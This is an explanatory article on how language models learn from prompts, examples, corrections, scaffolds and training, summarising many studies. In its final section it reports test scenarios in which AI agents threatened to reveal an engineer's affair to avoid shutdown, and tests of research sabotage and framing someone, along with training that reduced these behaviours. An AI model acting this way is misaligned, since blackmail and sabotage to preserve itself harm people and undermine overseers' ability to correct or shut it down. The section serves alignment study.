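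Adding the intermediate step to the combined examples didn't reliably fix this. Rewriting each simple example in the same form as the combined ones did help. A special symbol replaced the missing step, so the format showed where each skill belonged. Liu and colleagues had shuffled all the examples together without explaining how they were related, so a sentence of explanation might also have helped. Most of the models were several years old, and the results may not hold for current reasoning models.

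### When more examples are likely to help

More examples help most when each one adds information the model needs, as the Kalamang sentences did by supplying words. A labelled photograph can do the same by showing what a category looks like. Each additional example also makes it more likely that the prompt contains something close to the next question. In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024), Gemini kept improving with more examples when it had to identify what a speaker wanted or work out a date. It didn't improve at tracking seven objects as people swapped them. Earlier answers don't supply the working that a new set of swaps needs.

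*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found the same difference in newer models. Classification improved steadily with more examples, while accuracy on reasoning problems was unstable and often fell, even though the examples included the reasoning. This happened in models without built-in reasoning, including one with 70 billion weights. Accuracy can still improve when the examples break a task into steps that are easy to copy. Agarwal and colleagues had Gemini write whether the count so far was odd or even after each of 20 digits, and Gemini kept improving as they added examples.

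*Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) found that models were worse at learning a pattern from examples when it consisted of rarer tokens, even though the pattern was no more complicated. A model might therefore learn an invented notation better from the same examples if its symbols are common words or letters.

A random selection of examples may leave out rare answers, so the user has to include them deliberately. Adding examples can lower accuracy as well as raise it, so the user can hold back a few dozen labelled cases and test the prompt on them with 10, 50 and 100 examples before adding more.

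## Experiments in which the model is corrected

When a model still gives a wrong answer after being given rules and examples, most users try to correct it. They can ask it to check its own work, which adds no new information about the task. A person or another model that has the right answer can explain the mistake. An environment can also supply the correction, as when an interpreter runs the model's program and returns an error. These corrections add very different information to the context, and their effects also differ.

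### A model that reviews its own answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-review on school arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its context. It did this twice.

| Model | Arithmetic, first answer | Arithmetic, after two reviews | Everyday knowledge, first answer | Everyday knowledge, after two reviews |
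|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

Every score fell. The models could not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so when asked to look for problems, they changed some answers that had been right. Rewording the request didn't help.

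Earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so a review could never change a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the everyday questions. Guessing would produce most of that gain. Each question has five options, so ruling out each wrong choice and guessing among the rest would fix half of the errors in two rounds (¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½) and raise the score to 87.9%.

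Another reported gain from self-correction came from a review prompt that described the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. The task was to write text containing a list of concepts, and self-correction had raised the model's score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any self-correction, which then lowered the score to 75.1.

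These results are now mainly of historical interest, because reasoning models already check and revise their steps in the chain of thought before the user sees an answer. Asking them to review an answer without saying what is wrong with it may still add little. General criticism didn't help GPT-5.1 on CL-bench, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept missing the Greek accents when it checked its work. A current model that can run code can test its program, which is better than rereading it.

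### Hints from a model that knows the answer

An informed critic removes the main weakness of self-review, because the critic knows whether the answer is wrong and why. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, measured how much a model can gain from such a critic:

1. A solver model answers a question.
2. If the answer is right, the question counts as solved and the solver doesn't see it again.
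3. If it is wrong, a feedback model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads all the attempts so far, the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a full solution. It explains what went wrong without revealing the answer, and a filter masks the answer if it slips out.
4. The solver tries again, with every earlier attempt and all the feedback in its context. This continues for up to ten rounds.

The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks covered competition mathematics, trivia, exam questions in many subjects, graduate-level science and two kinds of five-digit multiplication.

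Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds of feedback, and then the gains slowed. Detailed feedback helped much more than telling the model only that its answer was wrong. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 with detailed feedback but only 14 when the feedback was just "The answer is wrong!"

But every solver levelled off below the target, the score it would have reached if it had fully used all the sound feedback. On AIME, even the best models finished 15–25% below it. Solved questions stayed solved, so a score could never fall, and a lucky guess in any round counted permanently. On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong, although they could have eliminated those options and tried the others.

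The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the two Claude models' remaining failures on four of the tasks. Depending on the task, it attributed up to 31% of these failures to poor feedback and between 63% and 100% to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver did not act on it.

Jiang and colleagues then looked for a cause and found no support for several obvious candidates:

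- **Confidence:** solvers that gave their first answer a high probability were no more likely to stay wrong.
- **Familiarity:** on trivia questions, accuracy showed no consistent link with how often people look up the subject on Wikipedia.
- **Length of the reasoning:** questions that needed more steps were hardly more resistant.
- **The questions themselves:** different models got stuck on different questions.

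More random sampling barely helped on its own. Results improved when the researchers also drew 25 answers at a time and threw out any the model had already tried, but still fell short of the target.

"Resistance" may be a misleading name for some of these failures. On ordinary five-digit multiplication, both Claude models became nearly perfect with feedback. The other multiplication task used hexadecimal (base 16), in which 25 × 4 is 94. No model got above 20% on it after ten rounds, although the feedback model had full worked solutions for both tasks. The solvers probably couldn't do long hexadecimal multiplication reliably, however good the feedback. Jiang and colleagues lowered the target to allow for faulty feedback, but they still assumed that a solver could follow any sound feedback. Trivia has a similar problem, since a hint that hides the answer can't supply a missing fact.

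The experiment also kept every wrong answer in the context. Repetition is easier to understand if those answers themselves have an effect.

### Copying a mistake and reading the error message

An agent is a model that acts through software by writing commands, known as tool calls, for example to search a list of contacts. The scaffold runs each call and, if it fails, normally adds the call and the error message to the context and lets the model continue. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether this record makes a model less likely to repeat the call. In six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, it made repetition more likely.

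Gumaan compared the probability of the failed call before and after the failure entered the context:

shift = log p(failed call, after the failure) − log p(failed call, before it)

The shift is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72. The average shift was 17.38 nats, which multiplies the probability by about 35 million. This factor is so large because it covers the exact wording of a whole call, roughly 17 tokens long. Each token became about 2.8 times as probable on average, and those factors multiply together.

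A call that started at one in a billion would still be improbable after such a shift, so Gumaan also measured behaviour more directly. Among four candidate calls, the failed one's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%. When the models always took the most probable token, they reproduced the failed call exactly on 0% of items before the failure and 19% after it. That 19% is an average over three models that repeated the call on 27–43% of items, one that did so on 3% and two that never did. The 0% is partly due to the design, because Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones instead of using the models' own mistakes.

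A model might repeat a call because it misreads the error message, or because the text of the call is there to copy. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded", and measured the probability again:

copying = log p(call, after the neutral reply) − log p(call, before the attempt)

reading = log p(call, after the error message) − log p(call, after the neutral reply)

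The copying and reading terms add up to the whole shift. For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, copying contributed 11.67 nats and reading 2.24, for a total of 13.91. If the model had used the error message well, the reading term would have been strongly negative. Averaged over the models, copying accounted for 83% of the shift. In a second test, on repairing Python programs, the error messages pushed the models slightly away from the faulty program, but the effect of copying was far stronger.

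The correct call usually shares most of its tokens with the failed one, so copying made it more probable too. But its log-probability rose by only 4.30 nats on average, less than the failed call's.

Neither a longer error message that named the right argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. A second failure with the same call added another 3.33 nats. Replacing the text of the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the shift.

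Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps for each:

| What happened after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| The call and error stayed in the context | 10 | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat | 14 | 24% |
| A description replaced the call | 8 | 16% |
| The scaffold deleted the attempt | 8 | 80% |
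| The call and error stayed, but the scaffold blocked exact repeats | 10 | 8% |

Deleting the attempt made repetition much worse. The model always took the most probable token, so the same context led to the same call. A chatbot that samples its tokens would vary more, but a user who starts again should still change something in the prompt.

Less repetition did not mean more solved tasks. The model often wrote ordinary prose where the scaffold required a call, which reducing repetition doesn't fix. The instruction not to repeat had the highest success rate but did not clearly reduce repetition, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why.

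These models are tiny by current standards. Within each family, the larger model had the smaller shift because it copied less, not because it read the errors better. On a straight-line projection, the shift would reach zero at about 38 billion weights, but Gumaan argues against trusting this figure because leaving out a single model moves it to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. The study identifies a mechanism that could explain why chatbots repeat corrected mistakes, but it doesn't establish whether that mechanism still matters in the largest models.

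### Tasks that arrive a piece at a time

Experiments on larger models also suggest that earlier answers do harm. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions and split them into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one per turn. One of their examples is an arithmetic problem:

- How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
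- He is preparing for a fight with his sister.
- He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
- He needs 60.
- Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, a model may answer three hours. The fifth piece in effect corrects that answer, because eight snowballs melt each hour. Jay therefore gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The model has to give up its earlier answer and rework the problem.

The researchers ran over 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, on six kinds of task that included programming, database queries and summaries. Scores averaged 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. Their replies were longer than the other models', and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions the user had never stated.

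The models could still do the tasks. Their scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. In the bad runs, the models tended to commit to a full answer too early and then build on it.

With two models, the researchers also tried restating the pieces, using four of the tasks:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
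|---|---|---|
| The original instruction, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o scored 90.9 when given the list in a fresh conversation, but 76.6 when the same pieces were restated at the end of a long one. The final message contained the same information in both cases, so the earlier turns lowered its score by about 14 points. A user whose corrections aren't working can avoid much of this loss by putting everything the conversation has established into the first message of a new one.

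These simulated conversations were harder than most real ones in that few people reveal a task in such small pieces, although GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became much less reliable when the task came in just two pieces. They were easier in that the simulated user always supplied all the information eventually, and a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the loss may be different now.

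### Learning a game from the results of one's own moves

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games that test whether a model can learn without instructions. It was made by ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of how AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. The model sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of available moves, but no rules or stated goal, so it has to work out how to win by trying moves and watching what changes. Later levels add new mechanics. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with a human baseline, and 100% means that it finished every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

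Frontier models could hardly play the games in ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The models often noticed what a single action did but failed to work out a general rule from it. They also sometimes mistook a game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout.

Success could also mislead the models. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second level required the game's real mechanic, which was pushing shapes into matching places. Opus kept to its theory and never recovered. If a test is too easy, passing it can seem to confirm a wrong rule, much as a short string can when a user is teaching a grammar.

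Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The latest scores in ARC Prize's *Results* are 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for the Carbon version of Gemini 4 and 100% for GPT-6.2. Many smaller or cheaper models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 2.82%.

### How the scaffold changed the scores

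Part of this rise came from better scaffolds rather than better models. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's standard scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this low score to the scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves, with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3% and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

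A more elaborate scaffold did much better with the same model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its theory of each game as a program. The scaffold tested the program's predictions against what had happened, and the model revised the program when they were wrong. The model then used the program to plan its moves. This raised the score to 95.35%, although when games went badly, the researchers replayed them at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

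GPT-6 Astra, released in September, shows the same effect on games that are not public. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which by then let a model carry forward notes it chose. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning and summarised long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. The adapter mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since even the lowest reasoning setting scored 96.7% with it. In one run with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 also had an adapter when it achieved its perfect score.

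The weights were the same with every scaffold, so the better scaffolds brought out an ability the model already had. But the model still had to learn each game in its context, because the rules of these games were not in its training data. The best models are now very good at this kind of task learning from feedback, at least in games with fixed rules where every move has an exact, visible result.

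The ARC-AGI-3 results also complicate the advice to start over. Keeping a long history helped GPT-5.6 Sol, while earlier turns hurt the models that Laban and colleagues tested. This may be because the histories contained different things. A model that sees only a list of failed moves may copy them, but if the history also includes reasoning and summaries, the model can use what each failure revealed. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same models in both kinds of experiment.

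### Writing a correction that can work

The MIU conversation of 2023 shows how a user might apply these findings. Telling ChatGPT "That's wrong, try again" would have left it to find its own mistake. A better correction names the first illegal step and the condition it broke. Here, rule 3 needs three I's in a row, and MIU has only one. Both the model and the user can check that against the string.

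It also helps to ask the model to show its work in a way that makes the next mistake easy to see. For example, the model could copy out the letters that a rule applies to before using the rule, as the winning A::B prompts in effect required. A program that checks each step would be even better, because the user would no longer have to find the errors.

The gains slowed early in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, so if two or three specific corrections don't work, a fourth in the same conversation probably won't either. The user can start a new conversation that includes the four correct rules, the condition the model overlooked and a description of the mistake, but not the failed derivation. If the model still can't apply one rule to one short string, the step is probably beyond it, and more explanation is unlikely to help.

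## The same material taught by prompt and by training

Fine-tuning is the usual alternative when prompting fails. Researchers who taught models the same material both ways found that fine-tuning worked better when a model had to absorb a pattern from many examples, while prompting worked better when it had to draw conclusions from stated facts.

### A grammar learned from sample strings

Ghosh, Das and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on invented context-free languages. The models got no rules or instructions, only sample strings. These went either into the prompt, separated by semicolons, or into the training data. The researchers gave each method its best chance by choosing the best number of passes through the training data and the best number of repetitions in the prompt. (Repeating strings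 in the prompt only made the results worse.)

The strings of the main language consist of digits. Its lowest rules produce three kinds of group, each with two spellings:

- 31 or 123
- 65 or 645
- 987 or 87

Higher rules combine one group of each kind into a block, and blocks into longer sequences, so a complete string has 30 to 72 digits. There are billions of these strings, far too many to memorise.

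A model that has learned the language should find valid strings more probable than invalid ones. The researchers made invalid strings by adding, deleting or replacing a single digit. For example, 6531987 is a correct block, made of 65, 31 and 987, but 653987 is not, because no group consists of a lone 3. They measured how well a model's loss separated the two kinds of string with the AUC, short for "area under the curve":

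AUC = probability that a random valid string has a lower loss than a random invalid one

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The loss on valid strings alone would have been misleading, because teaching also lowered the loss on slightly wrong strings.

| Model family | Average AUC after fine-tuning | AUC with up to 32 strings in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
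| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the fine-tuning figures average over runs with 1 to 1,024 strings. With the same number of strings, fine-tuning beat prompting in most models, and its lead grew with more strings. Prompting came close in three models with about 7 billion weights, one each from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama 2 families. Given enough training strings, such as 512, every model passed 0.99.

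How well prompting worked depended heavily on the model, not just on its size. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, scored at least 0.75, while Llama 3.1 8B scored below 0.6. It also depended on which tokens represented the language. In one Qwen model, replacing the digits with other symbols affected the results more than switching to a different grammar, and prompting worked worst with tokens that rarely occur in pretraining text. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the choice of symbols.

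A model could score high on this test by learning only the six digit groups, and not the higher rules that arrange them, because practically any single edit that makes a string invalid also breaks one of those groups. Unlike the grammar for "aabb", this one has no rule that leads back to itself, so it doesn't test nesting of unlimited depth. Fine-tuning also beat prompting on a second grammar in the study, which links distant parts of a string.

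Ghosh and colleagues next changed between one and five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the altered languages without further teaching. The two methods did about equally well, and both generalized only to the language closest to the original. This is hardly a failure of either method, since even a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly would have no way of knowing the new rules.

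Prompting may catch up with fine-tuning in models above 13 billion weights. Ghosh and colleagues found that larger models were often better at learning from a prompt but not at learning from fine-tuning, where every model could already come close to a perfect score. This casts doubt on their expectation that fine-tuning will keep its lead because both methods should improve with size. The study also left out models trained to follow instructions, and it did not let the models reason in writing about what the strings had in common.

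### Facts in context and facts in the weights

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result with a different kind of material. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts and asked for conclusions that followed from them. In one test, the facts described fictional celebrities, and for some, the name always came before the description. For example, the model might read that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, then have to pick the right name for that description from four options.

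The model answered nearly every question correctly when the facts were in its context, but after fine-tuning on them it scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The training data also contained celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model chose one of those names whatever the question was. Its low score therefore reflects this learned tendency as well as a failure to infer the answers from the facts.

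The other tests used made-up words, and the gap was usually smaller:

| What the model learned | What it had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Femp are more dangerous than glon. | Are glon more or less dangerous than femp? | Context somewhat better |
| All glon are yomp. All troff are glon. | How are troff and yomp related? | Context much better, though fine-tuning beat guessing |
| Short articles about 110 renamed animals and objects | Reversed facts and simple deductions | Context moderately better |
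| The same articles, with only the parent category given for some items | Everything that follows from that one fact | Both did badly |

Fine-tuning doesn't always fail at reversals. With the renamed animals, the fine-tuned model did better than chance at them, perhaps because it could also use related facts in the articles to find the answer. For example, an article on eagles that mentions wings helps connect eagles with birds, even if the model can't reverse "birds include eagles".

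A preliminary experiment came closer to teaching a skill. The model had to apply an invented procedure to formulas, somewhat like taking a derivative, and some combinations of the rules appeared only in the test. Learning from the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples.

Both studies can be right because their tests require different things. In the grammar study, every string illustrates the same few rules, and the test strings come from the same source. Fine-tuning changes the weights slightly for each string, and the changes common to all the strings add up. In the celebrity test, each fact is unrelated to the others. Training on a fact makes the film more probable after the name but does little to make the name more probable after the film. When the sentence is in the context, the model can attend to it while processing the question and relate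 the name and the film in either direction.

The models differed as well, since Gemini had been trained to follow instructions and the grammar study's models hadn't. Neither group ran the other's test, so the explanation remains untested. Some older disagreements come from how the studies made their comparisons. Ghosh and colleagues point out that one study that found prompts better had fine-tuned for only one pass through the data, while several that found training better had compared different models or used unequal numbers of examples.

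Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to get the advantage of context through fine-tuning. They put the training documents into a model's context, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added this text to the training data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as context on the celebrity test and better than context on many of the other tests. The added text only spelled out what the documents already implied, so ordinary fine-tuning had failed to teach the model things that followed from its training data.

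### Training on the prompt's own examples

Test-time training combines the two approaches by turning the demonstrations in a prompt into training data. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied it to ARC, the set of puzzles from which the ARC-AGI-3 games descend. An ARC puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The method has four steps:

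1. Hold back one demonstration and treat it as a practice question, with the others as its demonstrations. Do this for each demonstration in turn.
2. Make more practice questions by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids and changing the order of the demonstrations.
3. Train a small addition to the weights on these questions, for this puzzle only.
4. Answer the real question with all the demonstrations in the prompt, then discard the addition.

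A puzzle with three demonstrations gives three practice questions. Each question can present the other two demonstrations in either order, and a square grid has eight rotations and reflections, so a single puzzle yields 48 versions even before any recolouring.

On a sample of 80 puzzles, a model with 1 billion weights solved about six times as many with the method as without it. A model with 8 billion weights used the method to solve 53.0% of the public validation puzzles. Combined with a system that writes programs, it solved 61.9%, about as many as an average person. The demonstrations were in the prompt with or without the method, so the model had evidently not learned all it could from them by reading alone.

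Some of the improvement came from the researchers' knowledge of the puzzles. The small model solved 55% fewer puzzles without the rotations and other transformations. From these it could learn that a puzzle's rule normally still applies when the puzzle is rotated, which the demonstrations didn't show. The models had also been fine-tuned beforehand on other puzzles of the same kind.

The same study makes a cleaner comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult text tasks. The model scored 40.9% with no demonstrations and 50.5% with ten in the prompt. Training on those ten raised the score to 57.8%. The biggest gains, 20 to 50 percentage points, came on a few tasks, including Dyck languages (sets of strings with correctly matched brackets). This agrees with Ghosh and colleagues' finding that models learn the pattern in a set of strings well through training.

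*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's ARC competition, describes test-time training as a dominant approach among entries based on language models. It predicted that the method would become the main way for such systems to improve on tasks unlike their pretraining. Research on the method continues, and *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) examines how the amounts of both kinds of training affect two ARC systems. But the prediction looks doubtful now that the strongest models can learn the ARC-AGI-3 games from the record in their context.

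### Searching for a better prompt

Reinforcement learning improves a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and changing the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. It can take tens of thousands of attempts, partly because each one yields only a score. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, tried to learn more from each attempt by using it to rewrite the prompt, with the weights fixed. Their program repeats this cycle:

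1. Run the current prompt on a few tasks, keeping the model's reasoning and any comments from the grader, such as an error message.
2. Show this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions.
3. Test the new prompt on the same tasks and keep it if it scores higher.

The program keeps prompts that do best on some particular task, even if another prompt has a better average, since they may contain a useful lesson that the others lack. It can build on one of these prompts or combine two of them.

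One task required a model to write a second search query after the first had found only part of an answer. The original prompt was a single line naming the inputs and the output. The final prompt explained that the missing document often covers a broader subject than the one already found. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. Someone who knew the task well could have written this advice.

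In tests on six tasks, GEPA beat a common form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average and by up to 20%. The training used 24,000 attempts, while GEPA needed as few as about 700, a thirty-fifth as many. So a long search for a prompt can compete with training, at least for the 8-billion-weight model tested. But Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts for reinforcement learning, and a longer training run might have done better.

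GEPA also had a grader that could recognise a right answer, which the entrants in the Ancient Greek contest lacked. GEPA's success suggests that on these six tasks the model mainly needed advice that fits on a page. The method would not help much if the model couldn't carry out the advice.

### Whether training adds ability

It is natural to assume that prompting elicits abilities and training adds them. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, challenged the second half of this. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, counting a problem as solved if any one of many attempts was correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

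chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts before training and 90% afterwards. It must have had the ability before training, because it would have had a 99.3% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts. A test with only one attempt makes the improvement look like a new ability.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones solved more problems when given enough attempts. Training made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but often narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all. Six reinforcement learning methods gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, could add new patterns of reasoning.

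A model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing will find it within 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore also examined the models' reasoning, and found that the trained models' solutions were of a kind the untrained models already produced.

It is less clear how much follows from this. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the solution about 36% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. Whether this counts as elicitation is partly a matter of definition, and the distinction probably wouldn't matter to a user.

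Reinforcement learning is more clearly limited when a model never succeeds, because there are no successful attempts to reinforce. One remedy is a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems that usually starts with easier ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond what the original model could do.

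Practitioners' accounts differ less than the papers' findings do. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed three researchers who train models. According to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese summary, *我们距離RSI还有多远*, Beren Millidge said that earlier training on large amounts of artificial reasoning text takes a model 80% of the way to its final form, and that reinforcement learning then refines what is there. Charlie O'Neill described single tasks on which the success rate jumps from 0.5% to 90%. The example above shows the same pattern, which fits either description.

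Recent achievements make a strict limit hard to believe. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel describes models going from barely solving competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. No realistic number of attempts by a 2024 model would have produced that solution. But the newer models also had better pretraining, so we can't tell from their success how much reinforcement learning contributed. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities a model already has, which is why evaluators use it to look for hidden ones.

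### Saved notes and changed weights

Saved notes can carry a lesson into later conversations without changing the rest of the model's behaviour, but they can only contain what someone has put into words. Changed weights can also contain what nobody has put into words, although it is much harder to find out what they contain or to undo one part of it.

Patel (2025) argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that notes are a poor substitute for learning on the job. Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with a podcast, for instance by tidying transcripts and picking out clips. The models were fairly good at this from the start, but they didn't improve over the months the way a human editor would.

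Patel compares teaching a model by prompt to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. At a student's first mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played either. No student learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. Patel found that models did learn within a session. A model's suggestions for the next paragraph of an essay got noticeably better after Patel had rewritten several others. Summarizing the session lost this progress. Even in programming, Claude Code would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

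The saxophone comparison fits best when the model lacks the parts of a skill. A beginner can't learn the saxophone from a letter, but a professional can learn a lot from written notes on a new piece. A model that already has the parts, as Claude did with Lattice, can learn from notes in the same way. GEPA's prompts are also notes that outlast the session, and they worked, but GEPA could test each version on many scored tasks. Nobody had a program to score how well an edit matched Patel's taste.

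Updating the weights after every lesson also has problems. Zhang reports that the coding company Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model every five hours and, if it has improved, releases that same version to all customers. O'Neill said that when developers instead fine-tune a model with small updates for one company or task, the model starts to lose its general abilities after a few hundred updates, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less than fine-tuning does, so it preserves old abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

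Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes him as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas that he and Javed have worked on. They have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they have an interest in saying so. A cure that works in frontier models would be better evidence.

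In 2025, Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn office work on the job as easily as a person. By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because AI would speed up AI research. Patel's complaint about how AI learns has changed less, and *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor".

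Learning on the job may matter less than this suggests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in a reply, *dwarkesh patel on continual learning*, that today's models could transform the economy without it, because people would arrange work around what the models can do. For example, an office could write down its preferences in more detail than it needed to for a human colleague. That would help with rules people can state, but probably not with an editor's sense of what is interesting.

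### Training a model to behave well

Lessons about conduct raise the same question of what carries over. In one of Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do such things. They tested whether the trained models would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

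| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone did little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped far more. But training on scenarios like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, so the model may have learned little beyond how to act in such scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations unlike them it misbehaved more often than the later Claude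 Opus 4.5.

The advice carried over much better. In those conversations a person has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, whereas in the tests the AI has to act. Training on them also gave the best overall result on the audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

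In another approach, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, with no example conversations. This cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents also taught the facts in the constitution better than the same content rewritten as questions and answers.

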